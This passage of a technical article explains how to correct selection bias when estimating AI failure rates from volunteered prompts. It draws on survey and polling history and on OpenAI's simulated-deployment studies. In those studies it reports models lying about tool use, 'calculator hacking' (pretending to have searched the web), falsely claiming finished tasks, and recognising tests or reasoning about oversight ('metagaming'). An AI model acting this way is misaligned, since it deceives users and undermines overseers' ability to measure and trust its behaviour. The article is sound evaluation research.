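| 2 | 0.76% | 2.93% |
| 4 | 0.38% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.15% | 12.3% |

The evaluator often only needs to know whether the rate is above a threshold. Suppose the developer will restrict the assistant if more than 2% of its responses fail. The estimate reaches 2% when successes are 1.35 times as likely as failures to enter the data. For a threshold of 3%, the ratio is 2.05. When failures are rare, dividing the threshold by the estimate gives nearly the same ratios, here 2/1.5 = 1.33 and 3/1.5 = 2.

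This way of arguing goes back to a dispute about smoking. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain the association between smoking and lung cancer. As Zhao and colleagues recount, Cornfield and others calculated in 1959 that such a predisposition would have to be nine times as prevalent among smokers as among non-smokers. Few people found that plausible, which strengthened the case against smoking. An unrecorded factor could plausibly produce a ratio of 1.35, however. Urgency, which was unrecorded in the earlier example, produced a ratio of 1.8 for health prompts. The true failure rate there was 2.1%, so an evaluator who relied on the 1.5% estimate to conclude that the rate was below a 2% threshold would have been wrong.

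### Choosing a defensible ratio

The evaluation set doesn't contain the information needed to estimate the ratio, and *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* warns that such parameters often rest on subjective guesses. Three comparisons can make the guess less arbitrary.

The easiest way to judge how strong an unrecorded factor might be is to leave out a strong recorded covariate and see how far the estimate moves. Without topic, the assistant's estimate falls from 1.5% to 0.85%, and the odds of failure fall from 0.0152 to 0.0086. Omitting topic has the same effect as making failures 0.56 times as likely as successes to enter the data. An unrecorded factor that strong, acting within every topic, could put the true rate anywhere from 0.85% to 2.6%. A ratio of 2 is therefore a little more cautious than assuming that no unrecorded factor matters more than topic.

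Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what the evaluator didn't record. Urgency or a user's age may matter more than topic and be harder to observe. The comparison can also understate a covariate's strength, because correlated covariates capture part of its effect when it is dropped.

A second comparison is between early and late submitters, because people who volunteer only after several reminders may resemble those who never volunteer. Suppose 8 of the first 250 volunteered health prompts failed and 12 of the last 250 did. The odds of failure rose by a factor of 1.5, so the missing prompts may fail even more often. But the difference of 1.6 percentage points has a standard error of 1.75 points, so it could easily be chance. The comparison can also mislead if the kinds of questions people ask changed during collection.

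Finally, the evaluator can compare a quantity known for both the sample and deployment. If an automatic filter flags 3% of volunteered health prompts and the developer reports that it flags 5% of health prompts in deployment, flagged prompts were about 0.59 times as likely as others to enter the sample. This is direct evidence of selection within the topic, but it is a good guide to selection on failure only if flagged prompts and failing prompts are largely the same.

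Epidemiologists did something similar in Interphone, a study of mobile phones and cancer. They gave a short questionnaire to people who declined the full interview and compared their phone use with that of participants. According to *Effects of Recall and Selection Biases on Modeling Cancer Risk*, people who had never used a phone regularly were less likely to take part, especially in the comparison group without cancer. One overall ratio would have hidden the difference between people with and without cancer, so an evaluator should make the comparison separately for each topic if there is enough data.

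### A model of selection from survey statistics

Roderick Little, Rebecca Andridge and colleagues developed measures that use selection on recorded factors to estimate how much selection on unrecorded factors there might be. The measures are based on the proxy pattern-mixture model. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* (Andridge, 2023) applied this model to the two large vaccination surveys that overstated uptake.

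The analyst first combines the covariates into a proxy, a single score that predicts the outcome. The model also assumes a hidden continuous tendency toward the outcome, which for the assistant would be a tendency to fail. A parameter φ sets how much selection depends on each. At φ = 0 it depends only on the proxy, so ignorability holds, and at φ = 1 it depends only on the hidden tendency. If d is the standardized difference in the average proxy between the people outside the sample and those in it, the average hidden tendency differs by

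d × [φ + (1 − φ)ρ] / [φρ + (1 − φ)],

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the hidden tendency in the sample. The multiplier on d rises from ρ at φ = 0 to 1 at φ = 0.5 and 1/ρ at φ = 1. With a correlation of 0.5 it runs from 0.5 to 2, and with 0.25 it runs from 0.25 to 4, so weak proxies give wide ranges. The analyst needs only the means and variances of the covariates in the population, which makes the method usable with published figures.

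Andridge built the proxy from age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, and averaged over all values of φ. The resulting 95% intervals contained the official vaccination figure in every wave of both surveys, while the intervals around the surveys' own estimates did so only twice. Setting φ to 0.5 gave estimates close to the official figure in every wave of the Facebook survey, but overcorrected the early waves of the Census survey. The intervals from averaging over φ were wide. For vaccine hesitancy, which has no official figure, their average width was about 40 percentage points for the Census survey and 30 for the Facebook survey.

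The same formulas give a much less useful result for the assistant, because topic has a correlation of only about 0.19 with the hidden tendency to fail. Three topics also fit the model's normal distributions poorly. The estimated failure rate is 1.5% at φ = 0, about 15% at φ = 0.5 and about 69% at φ = 1, so φ = 0.5 is not a neutral default when failures are rare.

Translating φ into the odds of selection makes its values easier to judge. Yiadom and Andridge (2024) did this in *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model* for a Census survey in which 17.7% of respondents had no complete score for anxiety and depression. At φ = 1, the model implied that about 75% of people with the worst possible score would leave questions blank, which they considered unrealistic. They found that values above 0.5 often imply implausible selection, and that the same φ implies stronger selection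 when the proxy is weaker. For the assistant's failure rate to be 15%, successes would have to be about 20 times as likely as failures to enter the evaluation set, a ratio that includes the effect of topic.

The model also assumes that selection on recorded and unrecorded factors biases the estimate in the same direction. Volunteers under-supplied the topics that fail most, so every φ above zero raises the assistant's estimated failure rate above 1.5%. If volunteers also picked out prompts that made the assistant fail, the true rate could be lower, which the model cannot show. Ratios in both directions allow for this. *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* (2020) presents a related method for questions such as how strongly failure rises with conversation length.

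### Omitted variables in language-model evaluations

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, separate factors outside the text, such as who wrote it, from information lost when software turns the text into numbers. They assume that covariate shift and overlap hold given the full text and the outside factors, but not given the numbers alone. The error of the doubly robust estimate is then at most

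ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

The evaluator can calculate σ and ν from the data, where σ² is the average squared residual of the outcome model and ν² is the average squared weight, but has to assume the other three. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in failure that the omitted factors explain. C_D² is the proportion by which including them would increase the average squared weight, and ρ is the correlation between their effects on failure and their effects on the weights.

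For the assistant weighted by topic, σ is 0.0915 and ν is 1.377, so the largest possible error is 12.6 percentage points times ρ · C_Y · C_D. Urgency explains just under 1% of the remaining variation in failure, which makes C_Y 0.098. It increases the average squared weight by 24%, which makes C_D 0.487, and ρ is 1. The largest possible error is therefore 12.6 × 0.098 × 0.487 = 0.6 points, which equals the difference between 1.5% and 2.1%. So when failures are rare, a factor that explains almost none of the variation between individual responses can still change the rate by 40%.

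Lin and colleagues tested the approach on GPT-4.1 with competition mathematics problems. The source was MATH, a public benchmark that the model had probably seen in training. The targets were two altered versions of MATH, one with changed surface details, such as the numbers, and one with changed solution logic. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both versions, and more so when the logic had changed. Their worst-case estimate fell as they assumed stronger omitted variables, and eventually reached the true performance.

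However, they located that point using graded answers from the target, which an evaluator with only volunteered data lacks. A sufficiently pessimistic bound will always reach a worse true result, so the experiment confirms that adjusting for visible differences was inadequate, but not that an evaluator would have chosen the right strength in advance. To choose the strength, they suggest benchmarking, either by comparing a simple representation of the text with a richer one or by deliberately omitting features.

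Most of the text representations tested did not capture the changed logic, so they gave that version an average squared weight close to 1, as if it were almost the same as the original benchmark. The weights would therefore look excellent in an overlap check, even though the two versions differed in the way that mattered.

### Grading a random sample from deployment

All these ranges depend on an assumed strength of selection. Grading a random sample of deployment cases removes the need for that assumption. The graders should apply the same rule that was used for the volunteered data, ideally without knowing which set a case came from.

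#### How large the sample must be

The required sample size depends on the bias the evaluator wants to detect. The table assumes an 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The last column also accounts for sampling error in the volunteered estimate.

| True rate in deployment | Volunteered estimate | Random cases needed if the estimate were exact | Random cases needed in practice |
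|---|---|---|---|
| 3% overall | 1.5% | 650 | 1,200 |
| 2.1% overall | 1.5% | 3,600 | 44,000 |
| 7% for health | 4% | 400 | 1,700 |

Detecting the effect of urgency on the overall rate would take about 44,000 random cases, because the volunteered estimate's standard error of 0.20 points is a third of that effect. Sampling only health prompts would take about 1,700. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore sample at random within the topics where hidden selection is most plausible and would matter most. The evaluator would still have to assume a ratio for the other topics.

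#### Combining it with the volunteered data

Pooling the two sets would restore most of the bias, because the 10,000 volunteered prompts would far outnumber the few hundred random ones. A safe alternative is prediction-powered inference that uses the volunteered data only to fit the outcome model and the random sample to correct it, which stays valid even if the volunteers were unusual. But topic explains only about 1% of the variance in the assistant's failures, so the interval would be only about half a percent narrower than with the random sample alone.

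Averaging the two estimates can gain more, at the cost of another assumption about bias. If V_r and V_c are their variances and b is the bias of the volunteered estimate, the share for the volunteered estimate that minimizes the expected squared error is

V_r / (V_r + V_c + b²).

With 400 random cases, that share is 90% if there is no bias, 56% if the true rate is 2.1%, and 25% if it is 2.93%. The evaluator doesn't know b, and the difference between the two estimates measures it only noisily. A confidence interval for the average also has to allow for any remaining bias.

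#### When the volunteered data becomes unnecessary

About 3,600 random cases would estimate the assistant's overall rate with the same standard error as the 10,000 volunteered ones, without assuming ignorability. If the random sample is larger than that, the volunteered data adds little to the estimate, though it can still help find kinds of failure too rare to appear in the random sample.

An evaluator who can't defend a limit on hidden selection tighter than a ratio of 2 learns at least as much about the overall failure rate from 400 random cases as from the 10,000 volunteered prompts. Six failures among 400 random cases give a 95% interval of about 0.55% to 3.2%. The volunteered prompts gave 0.55% to 3.7% after allowing for that ratio and for sampling error.

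The sample has to stay random even after some people don't respond and privacy rules exclude some cases. If the evaluator draws 400 cases but can't grade 20 of them, and 6 of the rest fail, the sample's failure rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 6.5%, depending on how many of the 20 failed. This range doesn't include sampling error. A developer may be able to avoid such gaps by grading private conversations internally and releasing only the counts. Where consent is necessary, the evaluator can follow up a random subset of those who didn't respond and weight their answers to represent the rest. *Practical lessons for phone-based assessments of learning* recommends this for surveys in Botswana, where the follow-up could include asking a neighbor to lend a phone. If 100 of 400 people don't respond, and the evaluator follows up a random 25 of them and persuades them all to take part, each of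 the 25 counts four times.

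## How corrected and uncorrected estimates have compared with known rates

Checking an estimate requires knowing the true rate, which most evaluators never learn. A few groups have been able to make the comparison. OpenAI used its own production traffic, pollsters used election results, and a group working on audio classifiers hid most of the labels in a dataset and tried to recover the score. OpenAI's test is the closest to an evaluator's situation, but it used uncorrected estimates. Most of the evidence on correction comes from surveys and polls.

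### Volunteered chats compared with production traffic

Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could be used to predict how often OpenAI's models misbehave in ordinary use. They took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. A language model graded the replies for misbehavior such as hateful content and lying about tools. They then compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic after each model's release.

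They measured error by dividing the larger of the predicted and true rates by the smaller. A prediction of 10 failures per 100,000 replies therefore has an error of 2 whether the true rate is 5 or 20 per 100,000. To avoid dividing by zero, they estimated each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of failures among N replies.

Estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat prompts and 1.75 with prompts from OpenAI's recent production traffic. For most categories, the average WildChat error was below a factor of 3. By the same measure, the hypothetical assistant's raw failure rate of 0.85% is off by a factor of 1.8 if the true rate is 1.5%, and by a factor of 2.5 if unrecorded urgency raises the true rate to 2.1%. The average WildChat error is therefore about as large as the error from ignoring both topic and urgency.

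Chance explains some of the error in the estimates, because the failures were rare. If a category's true rate is 5 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 replies will often contain as few as 3 failures or as many as 7. Even if the sample is unbiased, the estimated rate would then be too low by a factor of 1.7 or too high by a factor of 1.4.

WildChat was less useful for comparing models. It correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

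#### Why the companion post reports larger errors

Sheahan and Carroll describe a second analysis of the same kind, with more models and slightly different categories. They left out sexual content involving minors and signs that the model had detected it was being tested, and added biological risk.

| | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
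| Categories | 20 | 19 |
| Average error for misalignment categories | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| The same, with the model's reasoning hidden from the grader | 3.1 | 4.0 |

"Misalignment" here covers failures such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task, rather than disallowed content. The fourth row matters to outsiders because they usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning increased the average error in both analyses, though the difference was not statistically significant in the paper.

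Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences from the paper's results to the additional models. If the three shared models had the same errors in both analyses, o3 and GPT-5 would need an average error of about 5 to raise the overall average from 2.5 to 3.6. The paper's average of 2.5 may therefore not hold for other models.

Individual predictions could be much further off than the average error suggests. In the blog post, 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. For a true rate of 1.5%, that range runs from 0.14% to 16%. The predictions still distinguished common failures from rare ones, across rates that differed by a factor of 10,000.

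#### Agentic failures

The predictions were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agentic use, including lying about tools and promising to work in the background. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others, and they were also significantly larger on a second measure that allows for small counts.

The figure of 37 is better evidence that some agentic predictions fail completely than that a typical one is 37 times worse. An error can't be smaller than 1, so the average for the six categories must have been at least 37. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, unless the two averages treat extreme values differently. A few very large errors probably dominate the larger figure. Five models and 19 categories would give 95 predictions, and only about five of them can be off by more than a factor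 of 11.

WildChat's conversations are short and rarely involve tools, so this looks like missing or thin overlap. Even in this comparison, the production rates came from ChatGPT, where agentic conversations are far less common than in Codex. Nobody has shown how well WildChat predicts failures in a product built mainly for agentic work.

### What weighting might have added

Both analyses count every WildChat conversation once, so they test the estimate an evaluator gets by regenerating the responses without adjusting the mix of prompts. No published study appears to have applied density-ratio weights to WildChat and compared the result with production rates.

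Perfect weights of this kind might reduce WildChat's average error from 2.44 to about 1.75, the average for recent production prompts, which don't have WildChat's skew. They wouldn't remove any error the two sets of prompts share. OpenAI could test this by training a classifier to distinguish WildChat prompts from production prompts.

Outsiders know some of the ways WildChat differs from ordinary use, but not enough to compute weights. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) says WildChat leans toward technical use because the site that hosted it attracts developers. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites research that found more power users in WildChat than in a random sample of conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compares Australian WildChat conversations with OpenAI Signals, the company's published usage data, but cautions that the two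 may differ in period, users and method of classification. Weights based on such a comparison would treat any such differences as differences in use.

The larger WildChat release also has huge spikes in its later months, which *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) attributes to large numbers of prompts with identical templates for tasks such as translation. The paper analyzes only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of them. An evaluator who kept this traffic would be weighting scripted prompts along with people's questions.

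### Separating changed prompts from an unfaithful setup

When Williams and colleagues predicted GPT-5.4's failure rates from production data, they used prompts that people had sent to GPT-5.2. The prediction could be wrong because people sent GPT-5.4 different prompts, or because the test setup differed from the live product. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment in the test setup. The ratio of prediction to truth then splits into two factors:

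predicted rate / production rate = (predicted rate / rerun rate) × (rerun rate / production rate),

where the rerun rate is the one GPT-5.4 showed on its own prompts in the test setup. The first factor reflects the change in prompts and the second reflects the setup.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", OpenAI's name for a model using its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the production rate was 35.2, an error of a factor of 21. The change in prompts never produced an error larger than a factor of about 2.5, so the setup must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that they generated the replies through different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed.

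No weighting of prompts could have prevented this error. Although WildChat is skewed, its prompts elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the one in that model's deployment. Realistic prompts are therefore not enough when a failure depends on tools, and weights are unlikely to make up for tools that an evaluator can't reproduce.

The two factors can also partly cancel, so a prediction may match the production rate by luck. Only a rerun on the deployed model's own prompts can show whether it did.

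#### How often models recognized the test

Williams and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.2 could tell simulated conversations from real ones. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as ordinary use or a test. They also used a monitor to look for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how others are overseeing the model.

| Conversations | Judged to be a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
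| Production traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Conventional evaluations | 98.9–100% | 0.84–76% |

The judging model relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. These results are good evidence that replaying real prompts removes such cues. But the simulated conversations started from OpenAI's production prompts. WildChat prompts may be easier to recognize as tests, since some visitors to a free demonstration site are trying out the model. In production, conversations that the judge mistook for tests often came from users who were also trying out the model.

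### Prompts chosen because a model had failed

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts show how large an uncorrected error can be, and how much of it a correction based on past deployment rates can remove. The line that Williams and colleagues fitted for each category was

log(q) = α log(x) + β

where x is a model's failure rate on the challenging prompts and q is its production rate. They fitted it to three earlier models and used it to convert GPT-5.4's score into a predicted production rate. The table gives the results for several categories, per 100,000 replies. The last column is the production rate of GPT-5.2, the previous model.

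| Category | Production rate | Challenging prompts, raw | Challenging prompts, converted | Simulated deployment | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 13.7 | 16,900 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21,000 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5,700 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6,700 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 |
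| Lying about tools | 206.8 | | | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | | | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | | | 1.7 | 11.0 |

For violence, the raw rate was more than 1,200 times the production rate, and after conversion the estimate was off by a factor of 1.1. For hate, the conversion reduced the error from a factor of 146 to about 2. No other correction that was checked against a known rate removed as much bias.

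Most of that improvement came from knowing the earlier production rates. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 gave a closer estimate than the converted score in five of the nine categories with challenging prompts. The line is also based on only three points per category, and it was badly wrong for non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt but still misbehaved in production.

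Simulated deployment beat the converted scores in six of the nine categories. Its advantage was clearest when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, where it predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts. It did better than using the previous model's rate as the prediction in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. The previous model's deployment rate is therefore a strong starting point, and new evaluation data is most useful for detecting changes from it.

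### How much OpenAI's comparison can establish

The production rates can serve as known rates only for the filtered slice of ChatGPT traffic described earlier. The same automated graders produced both the predicted and the actual rates, so if a grader missed half of all failures in both sets, the ratio of the two rates would not change. The comparison therefore tests the prompts and the setup, but does not test whether the graders identify failures correctly.

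OpenAI developed the models, the graders and the method, and no outsider can repeat the production half of the study. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered. This is true but incomplete, because Williams and colleagues registered two sets of predictions. They registered the first on March 6, before the release, and the second, made with an improved method, on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

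After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found and corrected two mistakes. One correction strengthened the challenging-prompts baseline, so simulated deployment outperformed it in six of nine categories instead of eight. The other made the comparison with the previous model's rate less favorable. They report this and say the corrected result no longer counts as confirmatory. Their openness makes the numbers more credible, but independent replication would be better.

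According to the summary, predictions from production data have a median error of 1.5, the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger, and the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Comparisons between companies can't be checked against known rates. Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an auditing tool that generates synthetic conversations, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.973. Both could still differ from the ranking in deployment. The judge was an OpenAI model, which Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge may favor related models.

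### Weighting a partly labeled audio dataset

*Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues, 2026) tested density-ratio weights on a model that identifies where a recording comes from, such as a vehicle or an indoor space. The dataset had 1,620 ten-second clips from 15 kinds of scene, all labeled, so the researchers knew the model's true accuracy. They then estimated that accuracy as if only 50 to 1,550 of the clips had labels, repeating each experiment 500 times.

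They selected the labeled clips in five ways. The first was random sampling, and the second was picking the clips the model was least sure about. The third, "farthest traversal", repeatedly added the clip most different from those already chosen, and the fourth was a version of it that favored clips with many similar clips around them. The fifth, "k-medoids", grouped the clips into clusters and took the most central clip from each.

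The researchers compared three ways of estimating the weights, using a logistic-regression classifier, kernel density estimation, and nearest neighbors. The last two estimate how crowded the data is around each clip. All three used numbers from inside the model as covariates. The researchers plotted the accuracy estimates but did not tabulate the errors, so the comparison is qualitative.

| Selection of labeled clips | Classifier weights | Density and nearest-neighbor weights |
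|---|---|---|
| Farthest traversal, both versions | Close to the truth with up to 300 labels | Better than no weights, but still too low |
| K-medoids | Much too high with few labels | Close to the truth |
| Least certain clips | No correction | No effective correction |

Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues found mixed results for weighting, although they conclude that it consistently gives more realistic estimates. The best method for farthest traversal was the worst for K-medoids. An evaluator who didn't know the true accuracy would have seen two conflicting estimates and could not have told which was right.

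Reweighting failed on the least certain clips, probably because of a lack of overlap. Ignorability held, since the model computes its certainty from the same internal numbers that the researchers used as covariates. But a small set of the least certain clips contains none that are easy for the model, and reweighting the hard ones can't show how it performs on the rest. A set of user-submitted "tricky prompts" would have the same weakness.

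Random sampling was right on average without any weights, but the researchers still call it highly unreliable because individual small samples varied a lot. That seems too harsh for an evaluation, because an evaluator can use a confidence interval to estimate how much a random sample might vary, but can't tell from the other strategies' output how biased they are.

### Reweighting election polls

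#### The Literary Digest

In 1936, the magazine *Literary Digest*, which had correctly picked the winner of the previous five US presidential elections, polled voters by mailing ten million postcards. It took most of the names from telephone books and car registration lists. About 2.4 million people replied, and 54% of them favored the Republican, Alf Landon, who received about 37% of the vote and lost to Franklin Roosevelt. A random sample of about eight people would have had an expected squared error equal to the poll's squared error.

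The magazine had also asked people how they voted in 1932. According to Runestone Academy, a site that hosts online textbooks, about 51% of respondents said they had voted Republican, compared with about 40% of actual voters. The importance weight is therefore about 40/51, or 0.78, for past Republicans and about 1.2 for past Democrats.

Lohr and Brick (2017), in *Roosevelt Predicted to Win*, found that weighting the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll by past vote would have correctly predicted a majority of electoral votes for Roosevelt. But the weighted estimates still had a very large bias, so past vote accounted for only part of the selection. Chance, Kerr and Palmer, in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, suggest that the challenger's supporters may have been more eager to reply than the president's. If so, selection depended on the vote being estimated, and weighting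 by past vote could not fully correct it.

In 1932 a researcher named Robinson suggested a simpler correction, subtracting the error of the previous poll, which would have done even worse. Chance and colleagues calculated that the magazine overstated the Republican share by a state average of 4.9 percentage points in 1924, 7.3 in 1928, 0.3 in 1932 and 17.4 in 1936. Robinson's correction would have reduced the 1928 error to 2.4 points, but it would have made the 1932 poll 7 points too low and left the 1936 error at 17.1. An evaluator who borrows a submission ratio from an earlier audit also runs the risk that the bias has changed since then.

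#### The Xbox polls

A later poll had an even more unusual sample but a much better result. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used daily polls of about 346,000 people on the Xbox gaming platform in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of participants but just under half of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of participants but about a fifth of voters. The raw responses pointed to a clear win for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

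The researchers used multilevel regression with post-stratification. Their model predicted vote choice from sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. They then averaged its predictions over the mix of voters in the 2008 exit poll. The adjusted estimates were in line with those of leading analysts, who had combined hundreds of conventional polls.

Men were badly over-represented in the Xbox sample, but it was large enough to include plenty of women, so overlap held. The covariates also came close to determining the outcome, since a person's party, ideology and last vote leave little for an unrecorded factor to explain. The hypothetical assistant's evaluator is in a much weaker position, because topic explains only about 1% of the variation in failures. The Xbox team also had the advantage of publishing after the election, when a poor adjustment would have been obvious.

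### Adjusting opt-in surveys

Elections may be an unusually easy case. *The Accuracy of Measurements* quotes a task force of US survey researchers, which concluded in 2013 that samples of this kind had often done well in electoral polling but that the evidence was "less clear in other domains".

Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) examined a range of topics for Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* used more than 30,000 interviews with people who had joined online survey panels. It compared raking with matching, which selects respondents who resemble members of a reference sample, and with propensity weighting, which uses a model of who takes part. It also tested combinations of these methods.

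Pew Research Center measured bias by comparing the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality surveys, on topics such as personal finances, technology use and civic engagement. It notes that the benchmarks are estimates with errors of their own.

Without weights, the average bias was 8.4 percentage points, and no weighting procedure brought it below about 6. The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method. Adding political variables, such as party and voter registration, to the usual demographic ones helped more than replacing raking with a more complicated method. Larger samples did little to reduce the bias.

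Google (2019) compared its own survey product with Pew's samples and calculated that weighting reduced error by 24% for Pew's samples and 10% for its own.

In a 2013 test, weighting increased the error in 12 of 17 online samples, according to a presentation on the website of the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS, 2017). Weighting can increase error if it gives more influence to people who are unusual for their group. For example, a 75-year-old in an online panel may use the internet far more than most people of that age.

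In Pew's 2023 study *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, Mercer and Lau found that weighted estimates had an average error of 5.8 points for three opt-in samples and 2.6 for three panels that recruited people at random from postal addresses. Some of the opt-in error came from respondents who appeared to give false answers, and demographic weights can't remove that error. WildChat's template traffic is a similar problem, and in both cases the remedy is to clean the data before weighting it.

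### How much of a difference the covariates explain

*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) examines why the same experiment gives different results in different places. It analyzes 680 studies across 65 sites from two large replication projects, in which many research teams follow the same protocol. If covariate shift explained the differences between sites, adjusting for who took part at each site would remove those differences.

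Adjusting for recorded covariates usually didn't eliminate the difference. A substantial difference, known as conditional shift, remained among participants with the same recorded covariates. For an evaluator, the equivalent is volunteered health prompts failing at a different rate from other health prompts.

They also found that, on a standardized scale, the observed shift in covariates was often an upper limit on the conditional shift. This pattern could make sensitivity analysis less arbitrary. An evaluator could treat a large difference in recorded covariates as a warning of a large hidden one, much as the assistant's evaluator used topic to judge how strong an unrecorded factor might be.

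The pattern may not hold for volunteered data. Replication sites differ for many small, unrelated reasons, so the recorded differences can be representative of all the differences. But volunteers may withhold the prompts that make a system fail, so the unrecorded differences could be much larger than the recorded ones.

### Whether to correct by default

The best argument for routine correction is that the uncorrected estimate also rests on an assumption, that every case should have a weight of 1. The hypothetical assistant's evaluator knows this is wrong because volunteers submitted too few of the prompts that fail most often. The Xbox polls are the strongest evidence for correction, since the raw data pointed to the wrong winner and the adjusted data matched the best forecasts available. Pew's results modestly support it too, because its best procedures reduced the average bias.

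Correcting one bias can make an estimate less accurate if another bias was offsetting it. Suppose that volunteers send too few health prompts and also like to look for the assistant's mistakes, so that within each topic failures are twice as likely as successes to enter the evaluation set. The true failure rate is then 0.76%. The raw rate of 0.85% is close because the two biases almost cancel, but weighting by topic removes only the first and raises the estimate to 1.5%, about twice the true rate. The 12 online samples that became less accurate after weighting show that such harm is common in practice. Poorly estimated weights can do more harm, as in the experiment by Guerdan and colleagues, where weighting alone produced about twenty times the error of a plain average.

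The case against weighting is strongest when the weights use whatever variables are available. The weighted vaccination surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined failed this way, as did many of the opt-in panels. The case is weaker when the weighting variable has a large, measured effect on failure and a known share in deployment. The assistant's topics meet both conditions, so its evaluator should correct for them and publish 0.85% next to 1.5%. A reader who suspects that volunteers were hunting for failures can then see how much the weights change the estimate.
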